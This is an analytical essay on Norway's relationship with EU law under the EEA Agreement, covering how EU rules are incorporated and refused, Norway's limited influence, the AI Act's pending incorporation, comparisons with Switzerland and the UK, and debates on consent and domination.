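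The EU moved towards the newcomers' positions on several subjects. It cut the limit on benzene, a carcinogen, in petrol from 5% to 1%, starting in 2000. It halved the sulphur permitted in heating oil to 0.1%, though only from 2008. It also ended most remaining uses of pentachlorophenol, a toxic wood preservative, but gave five older members extra time.

The members could not agree on a limit for cadmium, a toxic metal found in phosphate fertiliser. When the four years ran out, they extended the newcomers' exemptions instead of making them drop their own limits. The three newcomers later kept those limits under a general treaty provision that allows stricter national rules. An EU-wide limit took effect only in 2022. Finland and Sweden have lower limits, which they may keep.

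It is hard to tell how much of this the review clause caused. The benzene limit came out of a wider programme on cleaner fuels, which the EU might have adopted without the newcomers. Still, the clause put the newcomers' standards on the agenda and set a deadline. It also let the existing members decide without the pressure of an accession. They did not commit to changing any rule in advance, and any change still needed the usual majority.

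### Before and after entry

The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 bargained first as applicants and, within a few years, as members. Pierre Gerbet, a historian of European integration, writes that the EU planned to start their farmers on 25% of the payments that farmers in older member states received, rising to the full amount only in 2013. The candidates lobbied together for more, and Poland hosted a meeting in Warsaw days before the final summit in December 2002. They won the right to top up the farm payments, partly from their own budgets. They also asked for a long-term rebate like Britain's but got short-term relief, including a temporary rebate of €987 million for four of them.

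Once they had joined, the new member states could veto the EU's spending plan for 2007 to 2013, because it needed unanimity. Gerbet notes that they insisted on their requirements and "used their weight" before the leaders reached a compromise in December 2005. Britain gave up as much as €10.5 billion of its rebate over the period to help pay for development in the new member states. They did not obtain a rebate of their own, but they reduced the one that Britain, an earlier latecomer, had won.

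Exemptions from whole policies have also gone to existing members rather than applicants. Britain obtained its exemption from the euro almost two decades after joining, in the talks on the Maastricht Treaty, which could not take effect without British agreement. Bonini mistakenly says that Britain negotiated the exemption on joining, and so cites it as a possible precedent for Iceland. Denmark's exemption from the euro and Ireland's from the Schengen passport-free area also came after entry. North Macedonia, as an applicant, has to accept the Schengen rules in full and commit to adopting the euro.

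An applicant that refuses the terms stays outside, and the members carry on under their existing rules. But if a member withholds its consent from a new treaty or a larger budget, it keeps everything it already has and the others go without what they wanted. A veto is therefore most useful when the other members urgently want a change. A member cannot use it to repeal an existing rule or to block a decision that a majority can make, as Britain found in 1982.

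The plans to withhold vetoes from new members therefore matter more than their temporary nature might suggest. If Britain had joined in 1973 with its veto suspended for ten years, it would have regained the veto in January 1983, the month the members settled the fishing dispute.

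## How does EU law become binding in Norway, which has no vote on it?

Norwegian voters rejected EU membership for a second time in 1994, so Norway never gained the votes and vetoes that Britain and Poland used to improve their terms after joining. EU law becomes binding in Norway through the EEA Agreement, and only with Norway's consent. Norway may refuse a new law, but it then risks losing rights it already has.

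### "Fax democracy"

Norwegians call this arrangement "fax democracy". North (2013), in *The Norway Option*, credits the phrase to Jens Stoltenberg, who as prime minister in February 2001 described Norwegian officials sitting by the fax machine, waiting for the latest rules from Brussels. North, who wanted Britain to leave the EU and take up Norway's position, relies on a page of the European Movement, a pro-EU campaign group, and not on a speech or newspaper from 2001. Stoltenberg may have popularised a phrase already in use. It was familiar by the time an article on the blog Phronesisaical (2005) explained that Norwegians used it because Brussels "simply faxes" them its new laws.

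After the EU adopts a law, several more steps must be completed before it has legal force in Norway. One law on genetically modified food has been waiting since 2003. Norway has no vote on EU laws, but North argues that it still influences them because Norwegian officials shape drafts long before anyone votes.

### Why Norway has no vote

Norway nearly got a share in the decisions. In January 1989 Jacques Delors, the president of the Commission, offered the EFTA countries a closer partnership with common decision-making bodies. EFTA then included Austria, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland as well as Norway and Iceland. These countries sold much of what they produced to the European Community and feared exclusion from the single market it was building. The Community wanted to finish that market before it dealt with applications for membership, and a partnership might delay them.

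Delors withdrew the offer of joint decision-making a year later, during exploratory talks. He said the Community would take EFTA's interests into account, but that joint decision-making would imply membership. The EFTA states pressed for it again, without success, in the formal negotiations that began in June 1990. It would have given them a veto over the Community's own laws, although they were staying out of its farm policy, its customs union and most of its budget. The final agreement let the Community legislate without them, but gave them the right to be consulted and the right to refuse the resulting laws.

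The two sides also planned a joint court, but in December 1991 the Community's Court of Justice ruled that such a court would threaten the independence of Community law. The EEA EFTA states therefore have their own institutions. The EFTA Surveillance Authority checks whether they apply the common rules, as the Commission does for EU members. It can take them to the EFTA Court, whose judgments in such cases are binding. The EFTA Court follows the EU court's rulings closely, so that the common rules have the same meaning in these states as in the EU.

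The Storting, Norway's parliament, approved the EEA Agreement in October 1992 by 130 votes to 35, according to a fact sheet from the Storting (2025). By then most participants saw the agreement as temporary. Austria, Sweden and Finland left it for the EU in 1995, and Norway's government had also applied to join. A few years without a vote on EU rules would have been a small drawback compared with the benefit of early access to the market. But Norwegian voters rejected membership, so the country has lived for more than thirty years under terms suited to a short wait before joining.

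### From a draft in Brussels to a law in Norway

The procedure begins when the Commission starts to draft a law in a field that the EEA Agreement covers. Article 99 of the agreement requires it to seek informal advice at that stage from Norwegian, Icelandic and Liechtenstein experts. The Commission sends the three governments a copy of the finished proposal, and either side can ask to discuss it in the EEA Joint Committee before the EU adopts it. Article 100 gives the experts a similar role in preparing the detailed measures that the Commission later adopts under laws already in force. EFTA reports that in a joint comment in 2026, the three states welcomed the proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which is meant to speed up industrial investment, but stressed that it must respect the EEA Agreement.

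The European Parliament and the Council then adopt the law on their own, and the agreement does not oblige them to change it for Norway. Officials on both sides must also decide whether the law concerns the EEA, because the agreement excludes fields such as trade policy, the common fisheries policy and most police cooperation.

If it does, Article 102 requires the Joint Committee to add it to the relevant annex as soon as possible, ideally so that it starts to apply everywhere at the same time. Many of the Committee's decisions are short and technical. On 30 April 2026, for example, the EEA Joint Committee (2026) amended the annex on electronic communications to add a four-month-old Commission decision on the protection of personal data in the United Kingdom.

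Under Article 93, the committee decides by agreement between the EU and the EEA EFTA states, which must speak "with one voice". Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein therefore have to settle their differences first, and any one of them can stop a law for all three. Iceland, for example, can block a law that Norway wants. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 inhabitants, has the same formal power as Norway, with over five million.

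Some decisions then need the Storting's consent under Article 103. This applies if a law requires changes to Norwegian legislation, affects the budget or is especially important. The government signals this by making an "Article 103 reservation", which makes the decision wait for parliament but does not reject it. The Storting has handled about 494 requests for consent since 1992 and was unanimous on all but 75. The Socialist Left Party voted against 54 times, the Centre Party 51 times and Labour twice.

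Over the same period, the Joint Committee added about 14,700 acts to the EEA Agreement. One request can cover several acts, so these figures do not give the exact share that went to a vote, but the Storting never voted on the great majority. For those, the government consults a parliamentary committee that meets about seven times a year.

One slow parliament can delay a law for the other two countries. The Storting approved the EU's third energy package, a set of laws from 2009 on gas and electricity markets, in March 2018. The laws took effect in the EEA only in October 2019, after Iceland's parliament had also agreed.

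The last step is to make the act part of Norwegian law. Under Article 7, Norway may choose how to carry out a directive, which sets a result to achieve, but it has to adopt a regulation as it stands. According to the Storting's fact sheet, regulations made up a growing share of the acts incorporated between 2012 and 2023. Norwegian legislators therefore have less discretion than they used to, though so do legislators in EU member states.

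### What a refusal costs

Norway can use its right of reservation by withholding agreement in the Joint Committee or, later, if its parliament, the Storting, refuses consent. Article 102 sets the timetable if the committee cannot agree. Suppose a law that already applies in the EU comes before the committee on 1 January, and Norway objects. The committee has six months to find a solution, such as accepting that existing Norwegian law has an equivalent effect. If it has found none by 1 July, the part of the annex that the new law affects is provisionally suspended six months later, on 1 January of the next year, unless the committee decides otherwise. Suspension can come faster if the Storting refuses consent, since Article 103 allows it to begin one month after Norway reports that it will not ratify.

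If Norway refuses an update to a rule, the suspension that can follow also removes existing rules that it was content with. This is the biggest difference between the right of reservation and an EU member's veto. When Britain withheld its consent to a larger budget in the early 1980s, it kept everything it already had.

How much Norway would lose depends on which part of the annex the Joint Committee decides is affected. If Norway refused a new safety standard for lifeboats, the committee might suspend only the rules on lifeboats. If it suspended all the rules on marine equipment, Norwegian makers of navigation lights and fire doors could also lose the automatic recognition of their products in the EU. The suspension would affect Iceland and Liechtenstein too, because all three countries share the annex. People and companies would keep the rights they had already acquired.

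The EU has never suspended part of the agreement over a refusal. The threat may work so well that nobody tests it, or the EU may have little wish to carry it out. Suspension would also hurt EU companies that trade with Norway and break up the common market that the procedure exists to protect.

Compliance does not guarantee full access either. In November 2025 the Commission limited imports of ferro-alloys, metals used to make steel, including those from Norway and Iceland. The EEA Council, the ministers' forum for the agreement, met about two days later. Its minutes (EEA Council, 2026) record that Iceland's foreign minister, Þorgerður Katrín Gunnarsdóttir, objected that the industry followed the same rules as its EU competitors. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis replied that the agreement permits such safeguards, and that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the single market but not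 to the EU's common trade policy. The case covers one group of products, but it weakens the promise of equal treatment that Norway receives in return for adopting EU law.

### The postal directive, 2011 to 2013

Norway came closest to using its right of reservation in a dispute over the EU's third postal directive. The directive, adopted in February 2008, abolished the last national monopolies on delivering light mail. Posten, Norway's state-owned postal company, still had a monopoly on letters under 50 grams. Opponents feared that competitors would take the profitable city routes and leave Posten unable to afford deliveries to remote farms and islands. Trade unions expected pressure on wages.

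Supporters could answer that the directive still required delivery at least five days a week and allowed a country to keep one stamp price for ordinary letters nationwide. Governments could also pay for unprofitable routes. And Posten was competing for letters in Sweden through a subsidiary while facing no such competition at home.

The Labour Party's conference voted against the directive in April 2011. In May the foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the EEA Council that Norway would not add it to the agreement. No Norwegian government had announced such a refusal before. The EU objected, and talks went on for more than two years, but no part of the agreement was suspended. The governing parties lost the September 2013 election, and the new Conservative-led government, which favoured the directive, withdrew the refusal that autumn. The Storting passed a new postal law in 2015, and Posten's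 monopoly ended on 1 January 2016, five years after the deadline for most EU members.

An election, rather than EU pressure, changed Norway's policy, and the winning parties had already wanted the directive. The dispute ended before anyone had to decide on suspension, so the case does not show that refusing is safe. The stakes were also modest for the EU, because few foreign companies wanted to deliver letters in rural Norway. The refusal postponed competition by five years but did not change the directive, which EU members were already applying.

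### Delay instead of refusal

Governments that dislike an EU law can take the less dramatic option of letting it wait, which is easy because there are so many acts to process. The EEA Joint Committee (2026) reported 223 decisions between 20 November 2025 and 18 May 2026, which incorporated 388 acts, or about two a day. On 8 April, 595 acts were still waiting after the EU's deadline for complying with them had passed. Of these, 214 were less than six months past the deadline and 381 were later than that. The total had fallen from 615 the previous October, and it was down to 556 after the committee's meeting on 5 June, according to Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

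Much of this backlog is procedural, because three governments have to study each law and agree on adaptations, and they can finish only after the EU has finished. But some of the older cases are political. The regulation on genetically modified food and feed dates from 2003, and the Joint Committee still listed it as unresolved in May 2026. Decisions can also be delayed while awaiting parliamentary approval. By 15 April, 26 had missed the six-month deadline for approval at home, up from 19 in October.

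Energy is currently the main dispute. In July 2025 the Joint Committee added three EU directives to the EEA Agreement, on renewable energy, energy efficiency and the energy performance of buildings. The Centre Party had left Norway's coalition government that January because Labour wanted to accept them. The EU's 2019 laws on the electricity market, and on the agency through which its energy regulators cooperate, have still not been added. Opponents in Norway fear that closer integration would raise electricity prices and weaken national control over power exports. EU ministers and the Commission want the same rules for everyone who trades in the market. Stortinget's *Informasjonspakke fra faggruppe på EØS/EU* (2026) reports that the Commission's representative criticised the delays, especially the energy backlog, at a meeting of parliamentarians in Vaduz in May 2026.

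Reluctant governments have done better by delaying EU laws than they would have by openly refusing them. Norway still trades electricity with its neighbours under the older rules, and no part of the energy annex has been suspended. But this depends on the EU continuing to tolerate the delay, since Article 102 sets deadlines, even though neither side has treated them as final. Companies also cannot be sure how long the two sets of rules will coexist. And a delayed law stays as the EU wrote it unless the EU decides to change it.

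### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has passed through nearly every stage of this procedure but is not yet part of the agreement. The Commission set out its ideas in February 2020, more than a year before it proposed the law. That June, the EEA EFTA States' *EEA EFTA Comment on Artificial Intelligence and Data Strategy* (2020) supported rules based on the level of risk and noted that existing law already covered many of the issues. The Commission had already chosen a risk-based approach, so the three governments' comment is weak evidence of their influence. Norway sent the Commission its own position in 2021, after the proposal came out.

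For much of the drafting, it was unclear whether the law would apply to Norway. The Commission did not at first mark its proposal as relevant to the EEA. The Council did so in its version of December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group reached the same conclusion only in autumn 2023, according to the government note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the text in December 2023.

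The note, last updated in December 2024, describes the act as acceptable and includes a promise to implement it quickly, so that Norwegian rules do not diverge from the EU's. The Storting will have to consent because the act requires new legislation and public money. In May 2026 the EEA Council stressed the importance of incorporating the act into the EEA Agreement. Yet Europalov's timeline, which runs to 16 November 2026, lists no decision by the Joint Committee. The newspaper Dagsavisen reported that Karianne Tung, then the responsible minister, told the news agency NTB in August that progress depended partly on negotiations with the EU over adaptations.

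As with DORA, the adaptations do not change the substance of the act. The government's note identifies two main areas where Norway will need adaptations. One is policing, criminal procedure and border control, which the EEA Agreement does not cover. Rules on AI use in these fields therefore fall outside the Agreement in principle, though some may apply in Norway through its separate Schengen agreement.

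Supervision is the other, more difficult area. The act gives the Commission, through its AI Office, the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. EU officials also supervise some products that a company builds on its own model. If Norway adopted these provisions unchanged, it would hand power over Norwegian companies to an institution it has no part in. Norway's constitution allows parliament to transfer significant powers only to international bodies that the country belongs to or is associated with, and only by a three-quarters majority.

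Financial law offers a possible model for AI. For the EU's regulation on crypto-assets, the European Commission proposed the approach already used for financial services, in which the EU's supervisory agencies prepare decisions and the EFTA Surveillance Authority formally issues them to companies in the three countries. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the AI Office might draft an order to a Norwegian developer and the Surveillance Authority would adopt it. This would satisfy the principle that EU bodies do not rule over non-members, but EU officials would still make most of the judgments. The Commission also had to submit its crypto-assets proposal to the Council, so the governments that vote on EU laws also help decide how Norway may adapt them.

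Norway, like EU member states, can still decide which authorities will supervise companies under the act and how to run the "regulatory sandbox" in which firms test AI systems under official guidance. Nearly 150 organisations and others responded when the government consulted on its draft law in 2025. They could influence such decisions, but they could not remove a use of AI from the act's list of prohibited practices.

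Norwegian officials may also be able to influence how the AI Act is applied through the committee that assists the Commission. Europalov's *Kunstig intelligens, komiteen for (C129100)* lists Norway's digital ministry as responsible for Norwegian participation. The officials would again have no vote, but the detailed measures discussed there can matter a great deal to companies.

The Parliament and the Council adopted their amendments to the AI Act on 8 July 2026, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS (2026). According to the Norwegian consultation paper that Teige describes, they postponed some safety requirements because technical standards, guidance for companies and arrangements for national supervision were taking longer than expected. Because Norway was behind the EU, it had never imposed those requirements on its own companies and had nothing to postpone. But it now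 has two EU laws on AI to incorporate into the EEA Agreement.

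## How much influence does Norway have over the rules it adopts?

Norway has some influence over EU rules before the EU adopts them, especially when several EU governments want the same thing as Norway. This influence is hard to measure because a law that matches Norway's wishes might have done so without Norway's efforts.

### Governed by Brussels?

Opponents of the EEA say that Brussels governs Norway, and supporters of the agreement concede part of this. Espen Barth Eide, the foreign minister, told the Storting in May 2025 that incorporating relevant EU laws was an obligation and not a choice. He also said that renegotiating the agreement to keep its advantages with fewer duties was unrealistic (Eide 2025). He still described the EEA as an agreement between equal parties, which is true of the legal procedure, since both sides must consent. But the EU had nine citizens for every EFTA citizen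 when the EEA states signed the agreement in 1992, and thirty by 2025, so it now has less to lose from a disagreement.

Two replies to the "fax democracy" slogan came from British think tanks that were sympathetic to leaving the EU and had an interest in showing that a country could leave and still have a say. The Bruges Group published one, North's paper on the Norway option. Lindsell (2013) wrote the other, *Fax democracy?*, for Civitas, and argued that Norwegians take part in early drafting and in the committees that work out detailed rules. Lindsell also argued that much EU law begins as an international agreement. For example, a United Nations forum sets many vehicle standards, and the Codex Alimentarius, an international food code, covers labelling, additives and pesticides. Norway has its own seat in the bodies that set these standards, while EU members often act through the EU.

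The argument about global bodies is sound for cars and food, but a separate seat gives a country less influence than the argument implies. In the UN vehicle forum, the EU can cast the votes of all its member states together, while Norway has one vote. Lindsell also claims that Liechtenstein had more say than Britain over the early stages of world trade rules, because Britain had only a share of the EU's seat. But Britain helped decide the position of one of the world's largest markets, which other governments could hardly ignore. The EU also wrote some of its most important recent laws itself, including DORA and the AI Act.

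### Two official inquiries

Norwegian governments have twice appointed committees to examine how the EEA works in practice. The twelve members of the EEA Review Committee, most of them academics, spent two years reviewing the effects of Norway's EU agreements sector by sector, from the labour market to fisheries, for *Outside and Inside* (2012). They found that Norway had adopted about three quarters of the EU legislation that applies in a member state taking part in all areas of EU cooperation. At least 170 of Norway's roughly 600 laws contained EU rules.

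The EEA Review Committee concluded that the agreement had brought Norway practical benefits but put it at a disadvantage in access to decisions. It compared the two qualitatively, without measuring them on a common scale. The committee was confident that the agreement had contributed to growth, jobs and consumer purchasing power, at a net cost to Norway of about 3.4 billion kroner in 2010. But it acknowledged that oil, high raw material prices and earlier reforms had also helped the economy, and that it could not isolate the agreement's share.

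The committee considered three things that might make up, democratically, for Norway's lack of a vote on EU rules. One was exemptions. Norway had obtained only 55 substantive exemptions from more than 6,000 EU acts, most of them many years earlier. The number is low partly because Norway had no objection to most of those acts and so had little reason to ask. But the committee also found that the EU had become less willing to grant exemptions.

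Norwegian officials could also try to influence the rules through the several hundred EU expert groups and committees they could attend. Counting these seats would exaggerate Norway's influence, however, because the committee concluded that the officials mainly gathered information. They seldom received clear political instructions from home, partly because Norwegian ministers had no part in the final decision and so had little reason to get involved.

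The committee also considered lobbying, and judged that the government could sometimes influence a few chosen issues if it worked hard at them. Norwegian employers and trade unions had better access than the government because they belonged to European federations that took part in EU decisions. Lobbying may well help Norway get rules it likes, but it is a poor substitute for a vote because voters cannot remove lobbyists.

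The committee's members disagreed about how much the loss of democracy mattered. Nine stressed that the agreements had protected Norwegian interests rather well and had firm democratic backing at home. Four warned that the EEA was gradually leaving Norwegian politics with little of substance to decide in the fields it covered. One member, Peter Arbo, signed both statements, which are compatible. The committee had no mandate to compare the EEA with alternatives such as full EU membership, so it could not say whether a better arrangement was available.

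A second committee reported in April 2024. Eldring (2024), who chaired it and came from a trade union, writes in *Norge og EØS* that its seven members included an industry representative, a retired diplomat and two academics. *The Committee's main findings, assessments and recommendations* (Norwegian Government) endorses the 2012 verdict and calls the lack of political influence a growing democratic problem. Guri Rosén, the political scientist who headed the secretariat, made much the same criticism when the University of Oslo (2024) reported on the committee's work.

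The 2024 committee was more hopeful about the EU's agencies, which help to develop and enforce rules in fields such as energy and aviation. Norway took part in 32 of the 48, and the committee had the impression that this had opened new ways to exert influence. It concluded more broadly that Norway had the best chance when its interests coincided with those of some EU states and no others objected strongly. It also distinguished influence over a rule from a country's freedom in applying it. For example, a government can defend its own reading of a rule in court even if it had no part in writing it.

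A dispute over temporary workers shows how limited Norway's freedom to set its own rules can be. Norway's parliament, the Storting, tightened the rules on hiring from staffing agencies in December 2022. Several agencies complained to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which took the first step towards an infringement case in autumn 2023, according to the Nordic Labour Journal's *EEA report reignites Norway's EU debate*.

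Changes within the EU have made decision-shaping harder. Norwegian officials have their best access to the Commission, but the European Parliament and the Council have gained power over the final text. Sloboda (2024), in *Law-Making in the EEA*, points to the closed talks in which these two bodies and the Commission settle their differences. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein have no access to these talks, so they need to win support beforehand.

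### What happens to formal comments?

The three governments can send the EU joint written positions, known as EEA EFTA Comments. These are public, so researchers can compare what the governments asked for with what the EU adopted. *Decision-Shaping From the Outside* (Karlsen, 2020), a master's thesis at the University of Bergen, examined 80 comments that the governments sent on draft laws between 1995 and 2019. It identified 273 requests for changes to the Commission's proposals and compared each with the final law.

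The EU met 39.6% of the requests in full and another 18% in part, while 42.5% got nothing. For countries without a vote, this looks like a high success rate. The results varied by subject:

| Subject of the request | Number of requests | Met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime | 16 | 81% |
| Energy | 31 | 74% |
| Transport | 34 | 62% |
| Telecommunications | 53 | 49% |
| Agriculture | 10 | 40% |

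Norway is a major energy producer and shipping nation, so the EU has reason to want its expertise and cooperation in these fields. Karlsen tested whether requests in these fields were more successful, using a statistical model that also accounted for factors such as the length of the legislative process. In the fullest version of the model, the odds of at least partial success were about two and a half times as high for energy and maritime requests as for other requests. But there were few requests in these two fields, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

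In the model, the odds of success for requests on matters specific to the three countries, such as their rights under the EEA Agreement, were only about a ninth of those for other requests. Karlsen suggests that this may be because no one taking part in the EU's decision argued for them. If so, Norway is least likely to get what it asks for when no member state shares its concern, which is when it most needs a vote of its own.

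The type of law seems to matter too. The EU at least partly met about 66% of requests on directives, but only 51% of those on regulations. This is discouraging because regulations also leave Norway less freedom in applying them.

None of these figures measures influence directly. Suppose Norway asks for 100 changes and the EU makes 58 of them. Norway's comments account for eight of those if member states would have secured the other 50 anyway, but for 38 if member states would have secured only 20. The success rate is 58% in both cases. The figures can also understate influence, because Norway may have persuaded the Commission before it published a proposal and so had nothing left to request, or because a failed request may still have prevented a worse result.

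Karlsen cautiously calls the result "preference attainment" rather than influence. The three officials interviewed for the thesis also found it hard to judge what their comments had achieved. Two thought a comment would hardly make a difference alone but could strengthen one side when member states disagreed. Not every comment is meant to change a law, since one purpose is to remind the EU that the three countries belong to the single market. Sloboda, who examined the comments published up to 2024, found that some do little more than welcome a proposal.

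Formal comments are also rare compared with the number of laws. The three governments sent three in 2024 and seven in 2023, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2025). Norway takes over hundreds of acts each year, so most of them receive no joint comment. Norway probably has no objection to many of them, but a success rate based on the few drafts that prompted a request is weak evidence of its influence over the others.

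### Carbon storage, consumer rights and masks

Tracing one law from start to finish gives better evidence of influence because it shows who acted first. Norway's role in the EU directive on storing carbon dioxide underground is a convincing example. The Sleipner gas field in the North Sea had been storing carbon dioxide since 1996, so Norwegian experts knew more about it than almost anyone. From 2002, Norway helped lead discussions under two marine agreements, one covering the North-East Atlantic and the other worldwide. These discussions led to rules on storage in 2007.

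The Commission invited Norway into the working group that drafted the directive, and the EU based much of the law, adopted in April 2009, on the rules from the marine agreements. This account comes from a Norwegian Government white paper, *Norway’s options within the framework of its agreements with the EU*, and the government has an obvious interest in reporting success. But the order of events and Norway's unusual experience both support the account. The case also supports Lindsell's argument about global forums. Even here Norway needed allies, and Britain, the Netherlands and key members of the European Parliament helped to secure the majority.

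The white paper presents consumer rights as another success, although the outcome was more mixed. In 2008 the Commission proposed replacing four directives, which set minimum standards, with a single law that would stop countries from offering consumers stronger protection. Norway wanted to keep minimum standards and avoid weakening its own consumer law. It sent an expert to work in the responsible Commission unit, met with its Nordic neighbours and gave members of the European Parliament specific suggestions for the text.

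The EU adopted a much narrower directive in October 2011. The Norwegian Government said the final text was significantly better than the proposal and that some points had changed in line with Norway's views. But the directive bars stronger national rules on most of what it covers, so Norway did not get the minimum standards it wanted. Many EU governments and consumer groups had also attacked the original proposal, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to Norway.

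Norway's influence failed more plainly early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the EU restricted exports of protective equipment such as masks, and at first it applied the restrictions to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as if they were outside the single market. It exempted them within a week, after they objected. *The European Economic Area* describes how they later had to seek a similar reversal when the EU restricted vaccine exports. These were emergency trade measures, so the usual consultation on new single-market laws offered little protection. The three governments were good at getting mistakes corrected, but years of attending meetings in Brussels had not ensured that the EU considered them before it acted.

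### Two neighbours that bargained later

Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more recently negotiated over the same problem. Both were prepared to accept dynamic alignment in certain fields, which means they would keep national law in line with EU rules as those rules change, without getting a vote on them.

| | Norway | Switzerland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force since 1994 | Talks ended in December 2024; not yet in force | Outline agreed in May 2025; not yet in force, with a start planned for mid-2027 |
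| Fields covered | Most of the single market | A few, including free movement of people, transport, electricity and food safety | Food, animals and plants |
| Right to be consulted | Experts advise the Commission on drafts | Experts advise the Commission on drafts | The Commission consults the government early; no part in the Council's work |
| Price of refusing a rule | Possible suspension of the affected part of the agreement | Proportionate countermeasures, which arbitrators can review | Left open by the outline, which sends disputes to arbitration |

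The British agreement is meant to remove most of the certificates and border checks on food traded between Great Britain and the EU. Northern Ireland already follows many EU food rules under a separate arrangement. Britain voted on much of the existing food law while it was a member, but it would have to adopt later changes without a vote. The outline allows a short list of exceptions if they do not lower standards or harm the EU's interests. If Britain refused an important new rule, the most likely consequence would be the return of the checks that the agreement had removed.

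Switzerland sought more protection against future rules, and its negotiators obtained a guarantee that it need not adopt later EU rules that would weaken its safeguards for the pay and conditions of workers posted there from abroad. This settles one of the most sensitive subjects in advance, so the Swiss do not have to persuade the EU each time. Switzerland can also decide on a new rule by itself, while Norway has to agree a common position with Iceland and Liechtenstein. Swiss voters can still demand a referendum on a particular rule, but as of late 2026 they had not yet voted on the package itself.

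If Switzerland refuses a rule, the EU may respond under the same single-market agreement or a different one, so a dispute over transport could affect another industry. The response must be proportionate, and Switzerland can ask an arbitration panel to check that it is before it takes effect. Norway has no such right when the EU and the EEA EFTA states disagree about how much of an annex to suspend. A Swiss government would therefore have a better idea than a Norwegian one of how severe the consequences of a refusal could be.

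## Is it unfair to bind states to rules they did not help to write?

Norway's limited influence over the EU laws it adopts is unfair only if Norway has some claim to more. The simplest argument that it has no such claim is that it agreed to the arrangement. Its parliament approved the EEA Agreement in 1992, and Article 127 lets any party leave on twelve months' notice. On this view, Norway has no grounds for complaint, because it knew the terms when it signed and can still withdraw.

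### Does consent settle the matter?

Consent carries less weight when refusing would seriously harm a state. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue that a weak democracy's participation in the World Trade Organization (WTO) is "hardly voluntary", because staying out would do it serious harm.

But consent can be valid even when refusing would be disastrous, or nobody could validly agree to a life-saving operation. It also matters who made the alternative so bad. A surgeon does not cause the patient's illness, whereas the EU did create the market from which outsiders fear exclusion, much as in Gruber's account of states that join and lose. Still, the EU had no obvious duty to share that market. Norway also would not face ruin outside the EEA, because its 1973 trade agreement with the European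 Community, which removed tariffs on most industrial goods, is still in force. Norway's consent to EEA rules therefore looks much more voluntary than a poor country's consent to WTO rules.

A harder problem is that Norway agreed in advance to a process for changing the rules. Norwegian legislators in 1992 could read the laws already listed in the EEA Agreement, but not later ones such as DORA or the AI Act, so it is not obvious that they accepted those too.

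Defenders of the agreement can reply that Norway consents again to each new law. But by then, refusal puts existing rights at risk, and companies have built their business around the market. Defenders can also say that people often bind themselves to a procedure without knowing its results. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club member who, having agreed to follow the club's rules, has a reason to follow even a rule that seems useless. Norway's legislators knew that the rules would change, although most expected the arrangement to be temporary.

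One remedy Buchanan and Keohane mention is to make states reaffirm a treaty periodically. Norway has never held a referendum on the EEA Agreement, and Norwegians born after 1976 were too young to vote in the 1994 referendum on EU membership.

### Can a well-treated state be unfree?

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason for complaint. A slave whose kindly master never gives an unwelcome order is still unfree, because the lack of interference depends entirely on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls the missing freedom "non-domination". One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's affairs without anything forcing it to consider the other's interests. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit extends the idea to peoples, arguing that no other state, international agency or multinational company should dominate them.

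If Pettit is right, neither Norway's prosperity under the EEA Agreement nor the EU's willingness to accept some of Norway's requests answers the complaint. But the EU probably does not dominate Norway in Pettit's sense, because it cannot add a law to the agreement without Norway's consent, and a separate court settles cases against Norway. The EU's power is least controlled after Norway refuses a law, when no arbitrator can limit how much of the agreement the EU suspends.

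Erik O. Eriksen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, thinks Pettit's test leaves too much out. Eriksen (2018) argues in *Political differentiation and the problem of dominance* that people are free only if they also help to make the laws they live under. Dominance can therefore arise when people have no part in a decision that affects them, when they have little bargaining power, or when they would lose too much by leaving. Eriksen thinks all three apply to Norway, but calls this "self-incurred dominance" because the EU did not plan it and invited Norway to become a member. Eriksen and John Erik Fossum, a political scientist at the same university, call it "hegemony by default" in *Second-rate Europeans?*.

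The argument depends on whether a people may give up some self-rule to become richer. Eriksen agrees with Immanuel Kant that freedom may be limited only for the sake of freedom, so economic benefits cannot justify the loss. This seems too strict. Every trade treaty limits what a government may do, usually for economic reasons, and voters can accept that if they can reverse it. Eriksen's test might also count almost any lasting agreement between a small country and a large market as dominance. But unlike most trade treaties, the EEA Agreement brings hundreds of new laws a year, so the complaint has more force there.

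### The Norwegian paradox

In 1994, 52.2% of Norwegian voters rejected EU membership, and the winning side's central argument was self-rule. *Norway's rejection of EU membership has given the country less self-determination* (Eriksen, 2014) argues that the vote reduced self-rule instead. Norway kept the EEA Agreement and signed further agreements on borders, asylum and police cooperation. It gave up powers as EU members do, but did not get a share in common decisions.

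The paradox depends on comparing Norway with an EU member. The agreement had been in force since January 1994, months before the referendum, so the result took no power away from Norway but left it without the votes that membership would have brought. Norway also kept control of its farm, fisheries and trade policies, which it would have had to share as a member. Eriksen's claim is therefore convincing for the single market but less so for Norwegian self-rule as a whole.

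Eriksen describes Norway as caught in an "integration trap" because its voters don't want to join the EU and no responsible politician could give up access to the EU market. But it is hard to hold the EU responsible for the voters' choice not to join. Eriksen also doubted that the EU would offer Norway a looser trade agreement. Britain has since obtained one, with more barriers to trade than Norway faces, so this option now looks available to Norway, though expensive.

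Norwegian parties seldom ask voters to choose between these options. Fossum explains this with the idea of "gag rules", a term that dates from efforts by supporters of slavery in the United States to keep the subject off the public agenda. The main parties disagree about the EU but need each other to form governments. When they form a coalition, they agree to govern on the basis of the EEA Agreement and understand that the coalition will collapse if one of them works to change it. The party that wants EU membership and the party that wants to leave the EEA therefore both drop their demands. They have reason to be careful, since three governments had fallen or faltered over EU membership, according to Fossum (2008) in *Norway's European conundrum*.

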